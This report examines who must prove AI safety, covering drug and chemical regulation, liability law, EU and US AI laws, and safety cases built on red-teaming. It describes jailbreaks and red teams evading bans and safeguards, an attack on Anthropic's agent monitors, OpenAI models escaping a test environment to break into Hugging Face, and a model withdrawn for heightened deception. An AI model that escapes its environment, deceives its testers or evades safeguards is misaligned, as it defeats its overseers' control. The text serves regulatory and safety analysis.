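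In 1962 Congress required drugs to have the FDA's explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs are effective as well as safe. The FDA judges safety by weighing a drug's risks against its benefits, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects that it would never accept in a cold remedy.

This protection also delays treatment. Starting in 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which the agency used to hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000, so by these estimates patients gained more from the speed than they lost.

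These figures don't measure the effect of the burden of proof, though they are sometimes used to argue against it. Companies had to prove safety and effectiveness both before and after 1992, and only the wait for an answer changed. An AI regulator with enough expert staff could similarly shorten the wait without requiring less proof from developers. Testing time is a separate problem, because drug trials can take years and an AI model would be obsolete after several years of testing.

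The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, also puts the first burden on the producer. Under a rule headed "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. But the European Chemicals Agency first checks only that the file is complete, and the company may proceed after three weeks if the agency hasn't objected. The agency later examines at least a fifth of the files in depth, and these checks have repeatedly found important data missing. In legal terms, registration imposes a burden of production but little burden of persuasion.

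REACH places the burden of proof on companies for some substances and on authorities for others. For the most hazardous listed substances, a company must show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict a substance that isn't on that list, authorities must show that its risk is unacceptable.

Even the stricter procedure can let weak evidence through. In 2015 a group of companies applied to keep using chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating. The European Commission authorised most of the uses in 2020, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of the authorisation because the Commission had granted it without adequate evidence. The applicants bore the burden of proof throughout, but by default they could keep using the chemical while they waited for a decision. A rule requiring AI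 developers to prove safety would also need to specify whether a model stays available while the regulator reviews the evidence.

### Liability after harm

Courts deal with the burden of proof again once somebody has been hurt. An injured person usually has to prove that the defendant was careless or that a product was defective, and that this caused the injury. This is hard when the defendant holds most of the evidence, so some laws shift part of the burden to the defendant.

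The California Supreme Court shifted part of the burden of proof to the maker of a product in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground when its load of timber began to fall. He jumped out, and the timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and better protection for the driver. The court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The maker bears the burden of persuasion, not only the burden of production, because the court thought the maker was best placed to explain its choice of design.

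If this rule applied to an AI model, a person injured in an attack would have to prove that the design of the model's safeguards caused the injury. The developer would then have to justify the design, and might do so by showing that a stricter classifier would have blocked thousands of medical questions for every attack it stopped. But the rule would not help answer the hardest question in many misuse cases, which is whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. In most other states, the injured person must also prove that the design was defective.

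British law goes further, and does so in criminal cases. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to do everything reasonably practicable for safety must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot*, a 2008 case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need only show that the employer exposed people to a material risk. They don't have to identify each precaution it missed.

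The employer only has to meet the civil standard of more likely than not. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2002 that putting the burden of proof on the employer is compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run a risky business and know best what precautions they could have taken. Both reasons apply to AI developers too. British factories have worked for half a century under the arrangement Adam Thierer objects to when he complains that precaution treats algorithms as guilty until proven innocent.

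The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines the usual burden with several presumptions. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose;
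- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

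The presumption about disclosure is the most useful for AI, because a claimant who makes a plausible case can obtain the developer's internal tests instead of running new ones. Complexity should also be easy to establish. Whether a jailbroken model is defective is less clear, since the directive asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a model that no one can jailbreak. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage.

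The directive also excludes much of the likely harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A patient hurt when a cyberattack shut down a hospital might have a claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that may cover some open-weight models.

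### Disclosure and proof in AI law

A duty to disclose and a duty to prove safety are easy to confuse in AI law because both can require a long safety report. The first requires the developer to report what it tested and decided, while the second requires it to convince someone else, before release, that the system is safe. An honest report that the tests were inconclusive could satisfy the duty to disclose but not the duty to prove safety.

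The table sets out what the main AI measures require as of December 2026.

| Measure | Standard of safety | What the developer must show | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The developer must assess and mitigate systemic risks, with no numerical limit | That it has done so, by following the Code or by other adequate means | A serious and substantiated concern, before they demand further mitigation |
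| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Risk is acceptable under criteria that the developer sets and justifies | Its reasons, in a report to the EU's AI Office | The same as under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the developer's own framework | What it assessed and found, in a published summary | A breach of the statute or framework, or a misleading statement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
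| Illinois's SB 315 | Much as in California | The same, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | Much as in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None | Nothing, since participation is voluntary | Nothing, since the order creates no power to block a release |

None of these measures requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The EU comes closest to imposing a duty to prove safety. A developer that signs the Code promises not to proceed unless the risk is acceptable by its own assessment.

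### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Act therefore puts the burden on the developer at this first step, based on a fact that is easy to check. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model made dangerous by training on biological data could fall below the threshold.

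Developers in this group must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another adequate way of complying with the Act.

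Under the Code, a developer must set its own risk acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, based largely on a model's capabilities, and a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold.

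Suppose a developer's criteria allow one extra successful attack a year, and its best estimate for a new model is 0.9, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2. The model would pass without a safety margin, but would fail with a reasonable one unless the developer improved the safeguards or ran better tests. But the Code sets no fixed size for the margin, so another developer could allow two attacks a year and reach a different verdict on the same evidence. The AI Office would then have to argue that the second developer's criteria were not properly justified.

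The Code also allows a comparison with existing models. A developer can do less testing, and need not bring in independent outside evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For the risk in question, the new model must

- raise no materially different ways in which harm could happen;
- score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin, on relevant tests of dangerous capability; and
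- have no known differences, for example in its safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

This is a sensible way to treat small updates. Unlike the competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks, it requires the reference model to be safe and not merely available, so a rival's reckless release shouldn't lower the standard. A developer may use a rival's model as the reference only if the developer knows enough about how that model works and what safeguards it has.

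A reference model must normally have completed the Code's full assessment, but the Code also accepts models that were on the market before its publication. The developer can't use such a model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. However, those grounds may be missing only because nobody examined the model closely. The American procedure for medical devices has a similar weakness, because it lets new devices rely on old ones that nobody had properly reviewed.

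The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can require further safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Much of the burden therefore moves to the Commission after release, though it can make the developer provide the evidence. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

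### From California's vetoed bill to disclosure laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. An earlier draft required safety measures that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harm, but the legislature weakened this to reasonable care. The state would still have had to prove its case in court. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

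SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that ban with rules much closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

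Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that all three states require large developers to adopt a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because they are so similar and developers release the same models across the country. Congress could still displace them. Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override some state AI laws.

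The state laws use publicly available information from other sources as a baseline. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One kind of incident is expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". California's SB 53 has the same exclusion.

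A developer can therefore disregard the risk from an answer that a textbook already gives, but not from one that only a rival's chatbot gives. This standard is close to a pre-AI baseline, with today's libraries and websites but without today's general-purpose models. Under it, a new model doesn't count as harmless just because earlier models pose the same risk. The words "materially contribute" support this reading, because a model can contribute to an attack even if the attacker could have used another model.

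The exclusion covers information, not a model's ability to carry out a task, and the phrase "substantially similar form" leaves room for dispute. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered over 50 published papers, and a model assembles them into one clear protocol and corrects the user's mistakes. A developer would be unwise to rely on the exclusion there, because the useful combination wasn't public. The exclusion also matters less than a baseline in a licensing law would, because a developer who finds a catastrophic risk must describe and address it but does not automatically have to withhold the model.

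### What developers have to show under the state laws

The Senate's version of the Illinois bill requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews their adequacy before release. But the developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if it is 90% confident that the model will add no more than one attack a year, and its tests support only 60% confidence. Releasing the model anyway would break the law, because the company must follow its own framework. A second company that promised only to "consider" such tests could lawfully release the same model on the same evidence.

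This gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts that, because customers and journalists can compare them, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could not lawfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak if its own testers had found one. But the state would have to prove that the statement was false or misleading, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

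*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028. Under the Senate's version, the auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the result.

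The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. This should expose a company that promises tests and never runs them, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe. A company that keeps a weak promise can get a clean report even though its safeguards are no better than those of a company that broke a stronger one.

Starting in 2027, the Senate's version also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a little like REACH's "no data, no market" rule, because a company that doesn't file can't lawfully operate. But REACH requires toxicity data before a company sells a chemical, while an Illinois developer doesn't have to publish the summary of its risk assessment until it releases the model, so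 the state may have no time to read it before the release.

Penalties in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft (2026), a technology vendor. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. Illinois's fines may be adequate for careless paperwork, but they would do little to deter a company that expected to earn billions from an early release.

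Another California bill, SB 813, would have changed the burden in lawsuits. Introduced in 2025, it proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models. In its early form, a developer sued for personal injury could defend itself by showing that its model was certified at the time of the injury. Certification would have been optional, so no developer would have had to prove safety before release.

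That is an attractive bargain if the certifiers are strict. If they compete for developers' fees, each has a reason to ask for less evidence than its rivals, and a weak certificate would block a claim that an injured person might otherwise win. A certificate that created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would be safer, because the claimant could still present evidence such as an internal test the developer never showed the certifier.

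### The federal order of June 2026

The US government has chosen a voluntary approach to pre-release access. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" before President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in May after prominent technology figures lobbied against it, and said he did not want a "blocker" that could cost the country its lead over China.

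The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so the order creates no comparable process for models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

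Early access could give officials time to repair government systems or warn a developer about a flaw. But the order sets no standard that a model must meet, and doesn't specify what happens if officials think its safeguards are inadequate. A developer can disagree with officials, or never offer access, without violating the order.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a requirement for licensing or approval before release. Lennett reads the order as explicitly forbidding mandatory licensing, but its wording is narrower. Officials can't use the section as a source of such a power, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. Later that month, the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5.

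## How a developer can prove that imperfect safeguards are enough

Few laws make developers prove that a model is safe, but a developer may still have to convince its own board, a court or a worried government. Test results alone won't convince them; the developer also has to explain why, for example, 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak means that few attacks will succeed. Engineers in other dangerous industries explain this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

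### What goes into a safety case

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety mainly by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make a company examine the safety of its whole system. Safety cases emerged as an alternative, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024).

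A safety case has four parts. The scope specifies the model, its safeguards and who may use it, because the argument may fail if any of these changes. The objective is the level of safety the developer claims to have reached. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments break this objective into smaller claims that people can check, and the evidence supports those claims.

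The objective has to be an outcome, such as low remaining risk. A developer that reports using the best available tests has described its work but hasn't yet shown that the remaining risk is low. Buhl and colleagues also assume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, which holds most of the evidence.

The easiest case to make is that a model lacks the dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case. Once a model has the capability, the developer needs a control safety case, which argues that safeguards prevent people from misusing it. This case is harder to make because it depends on what attackers do as well as what the model can do.

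### From jailbreaks to expected attacks

Clymer and colleagues wrote out a control safety case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant can raise this risk above T only by helping novices along one known path, such as making a particular kind of pathogen.
2. If the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its own procedures, the risk along that path will stay below T.
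3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place or improve them.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Claim 1 is easy to overlook, but if the assistant also substantially helps experienced biologists, the main claim fails no matter how good the tests behind claim 2 are.

Most of the work goes into claim 2. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and records how many requests each red team member has completed after a given amount of time.

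Banning red-teamers would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines the results into a curve that shows how long an attacker must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of answers.

The next step turns this effort into harm. Let a be the number of attempts each year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending t days, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The expected yearly harm is

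R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. To find the added risk, the developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R for a world without the assistant.

Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model needs r/Q days for r requests. If evading the safeguards takes him another E(r) days, then

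p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q),

where p₁ is his chance of success with the unguarded model and p₂ his chance with the guarded one. He makes the same progress, only later, and he may give up first.

This example uses invented numbers that match the earlier worked example. Each of 100 attackers gives up after 60 days, and 2% succeed without the assistant. With the unguarded assistant, an attacker makes five requests a day, and his chance of success rises steadily to 10% on day 60. The red team finds that the safeguards lengthen each request by 0.6 days, from 0.2 to 0.8, so he completes 75 requests instead of 300. With the unguarded assistant, he would have completed 75 requests by day 15, when his chance of success was 2.5%. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds 100 × (2.5% − 2%), or 0.5 successful attacks a year.

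| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Requests completed in 60 days | Attackers who succeed | Attacks added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% | 8 |
| 0.6 days for each request | 75 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.3 days for each request | 120 | 4% | 2 |
| 10 days once, then none | 250 | 8.3% | 6.3 |

If real attackers need only half as long as the red team did, the added risk quadruples. The last row shows the effect of a universal jailbreak, which requires effort from attackers only once instead of for every request. Like uplift trials, red-teaming can't measure the number of attackers or the damage from each success.

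### The baseline in the calculation

Clymer and colleagues compare the safeguarded assistant with a world where "no AI assistant" is deployed. They also call this baseline the existing level of risk, which could include risk from rivals' models, but they don't specify whether it does. This matters because using a pre-AI baseline triples the added risk in the worked example.

The printed formula for the baseline also contains what must be a mistake. It uses the chance of success with the unguarded assistant, but by the definitions it should use the chance without any assistant. As printed, the formula would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so any safeguard that slowed attackers at all would appear to reduce risk below the baseline.

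### Updating the case after release

A safeguard that passes testing before release may fail later, because many more people will be looking for a jailbreak and some will share what they find. The imaginary developer therefore keeps red-teaming for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

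Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month would be fast enough. They simulated many attackers who start at different times, followed by a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk rises gradually, because attackers still need time to use the help. In the invented example, an attacker who is 40 days into his attempt has made as much progress as someone with 10 days of unguarded help. The jailbreak gives him 20 more unguarded days, which brings his chance of success to 5%.

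In the paper's simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. If the developer needs one month to correct the problem, it has two months to notice it. The three months come from example settings and the one month is an arbitrary assumption, so the simulation shows how to check a response time but doesn't establish that one month is safe for any real model.

This kind of safety case suits biological misuse better than many cyberattacks. A novice may need months to make a pathogen, which gives the developer time to react. If an attacker could do large-scale harm within days of finding a jailbreak, a response that took a month would come too late. The paper leaves such fast attacks as an open problem. It also says the method works poorly when there are many routes to harm, because it is hard to build a set of test requests that represents them all.

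### When a failed attack is good evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) divides safeguard evaluation into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to assess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it co-wrote the example safety case to connect such evaluations to decisions about releasing a model. Naming the attackers at the start prevents the developer from claiming after a successful jailbreak that it only meant to stop amateurs.

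A failed attack reveals little unless we know how likely the attackers were to succeed against a weak safeguard. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong. A skilled team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time, and an unskilled team 10% of the time. Neither could break a strong one. If the skilled team fails, the chance that the safeguard is weak falls from 50% to about 9%, but if the unskilled team fails, it falls only to about 47%.

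Clymer and colleagues draw on the institute's principles in their advice on red teams. The developer should hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, and ensure they own no shares in the company. It should replace those who do much worse than the others. After release, red-teamers should have months rather than a few days to search for ways around the safeguards.

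The red team also needs at least the access that attackers will have, including the internet, other AI models and jailbreaks for sale on the black market. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team should see it beforehand. The people who build the safeguards should not see the test requests, because they might tune the system to block those and little else.

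Red-teaming would be more realistic if the developer penalised wrong answers. A novice may lose weeks by following a model's mistaken instructions, but a red-teamer who can submit any number of answers loses almost nothing. Giving red-teamers the right answers in advance would make their task easier than a real attacker's, so their failure would be stronger evidence of safety.

### Objections to safety cases

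A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to look for evidence that supports a release. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", but nobody can know whether an argument is defensible until someone competent has challenged it. Independent reviewers are therefore essential, and they need to see the developer's evidence as well as its conclusions.

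It is hard to show that safety cases prevent accidents, even when reviewers check them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of this, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective. This is a reason not to treat a safety case as a certificate of safety, but it is a weaker reason to prefer an unexplained list of test results, which would be even harder to challenge.

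The inputs are another weakness, because much of the evidence in Clymer and colleagues' example is "expert assessment", and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how much one input can matter. It considers a future in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

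Dividing the 12,000 extra deaths a year by the increase in probability of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average epidemic killed a tenth as many people, the same increase in probability would mean 1,200 extra deaths a year.

The best reply is that a developer who releases a model without such a calculation is also guessing, but in a way that others can't check. A calculation also shows how accurate the inputs need to be. In the invented example, with a tolerance of one extra attack a year, the safeguards are adequate as long as evading them takes at least 0.47 days per request, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the red team's figure of 0.6 is exactly right.

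Developers can also choose cautious values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf". If a developer doubled each of four factors that multiply together, it would overstate the risk sixteenfold and might needlessly withhold a useful model.

Nobody can check the final estimate against experience, because the catastrophe may never have happened, but a developer can check parts of it. The developer might predict that outsiders will find no universal jailbreak in the first six months, or that it will block any reported one within a week, and then publish the results. Repeated success would support its estimate of how much effort an attack takes, but would reveal almost nothing about how many people want to start an epidemic, so that input will remain a guess.

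Finally, real attackers may be better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues only require that each red-teamer be more competent on average than a novice, but after release a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has posted online. They propose that developers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, pay people who report them, buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them, and update the safeguards every day. This works against jailbreaks that circulate, but it may not stop a skilled group that finds its own jailbreak and keeps it secret. A safety case about novices does not cover such a group.

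### What existing frameworks leave out

A safety framework applies to all of a developer's most advanced models, while a safety case concerns one system. A framework can supply part of a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must justify the framework as well as follow it, for example by showing that a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers have not done this. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, though the series presents its authors' own views. They reviewed five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

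1. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model lacks it.
2. The frameworks often treat the test results as if they were the model's true capabilities.
3. They also deal mainly with risks that the developers can foresee, and make little allowance for others.
4. None specifies how much residual risk is acceptable or how to estimate the total.
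5. The developers therefore act with more confidence than their evidence justifies.

Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's policy as one example. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had evaluated every substantial threat, but it also wrote that it did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. They reply that a poorly understood risk isn't necessarily small, and they want developers to put numbers on their uncertainty, as NASA does, even if the numbers are guesses.

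A developer might answer that a probability for dangers nobody has thought of would be meaningless. This is a fair objection to a precise figure, but a much weaker one to a wide range backed by reasons or to a safety margin. The essay's complaint about residual risk has held up better than its claim that protections against jailbreaking tend to collapse within days or minutes of release, with no principled reason to expect improvement. That claim is out of date, because Fable 5's safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak.

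*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides more systematic evidence. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a risk-management framework that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

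The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
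| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which supports Collman and colleagues' charge. A company that hasn't defined its tolerance can't show that its safeguards keep risk within it. The gap between the median and the best practice was largest in governance, which suggests that many companies could improve quickly there without waiting for better science, for example by appointing an executive risk officer.

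Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, not behaviour, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company's models are 34% safe. They assessed whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work on the framework they used as a benchmark, so companies may reasonably dispute that benchmark. Some of the policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since.

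### Outside assessors inside the company

A reviewer who sees only the public model can test whether a jailbreak works, but not whether the developer bans accounts as quickly as it claims in its safety case. Embedded assessments could let independent evaluators check such claims by giving them access to the developer's systems, staff and documents much like that of employees, usually while working in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that nuclear regulators, bank examiners and food inspectors already work on site.

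AI developers had hosted two such assessments by September 2026. In March, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is a useful result for such a small pilot, and it suggests that Anthropic's own checks had missed them.

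The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

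Both assessments concerned the companies' internal use of AI, not safeguards against misuse by the public. They show that outsiders can work inside a developer and find real problems, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a released model's classifiers are good enough. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive promised an ongoing arrangement.

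Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. These conditions matter because a developer that could choose the evaluators' questions and edit their answers would still control the case for its own safeguards.

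### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability can bring complex new behaviour.

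The proposal focuses more on models that misbehave during training than on attackers who misuse them after release, but it includes a good way to counter confirmation bias. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, someone outside the training team would write a dissenting report on flaws in the safety case, with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the training run.

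Under the guidelines, a run would also pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time, and auditors would get enough access to verify the case. The leaders with a veto and whoever writes the dissenting report would still work for OpenAI, so the auditors are a more independent check, provided that they can publish what they find.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that full implementation would put the field "miles ahead of where we are today", though he doubted whether it would be enough. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could define what a safety case must contain, so that each company doesn't set its own requirements.

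OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to a news report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI had cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had shown more deception than its predecessor in internal tests. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a product because of its own test results, but not that the new safety cases are sound, since OpenAI first proposed them at about the same time as it announced the cancellation.

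OpenAI has since called for shared rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal would place the burden of proof on developers, but it does not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

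## A test case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to argue about what evidence was enough while Claude Fable 5 was already in public use. No rule had set a baseline, a tolerance for risk or a burden of proof, so each side used its own.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of its safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon is a rival of Anthropic and a significant investor in it, according to CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model*, so it had reasons both to publicise a flaw and to keep quiet about one.

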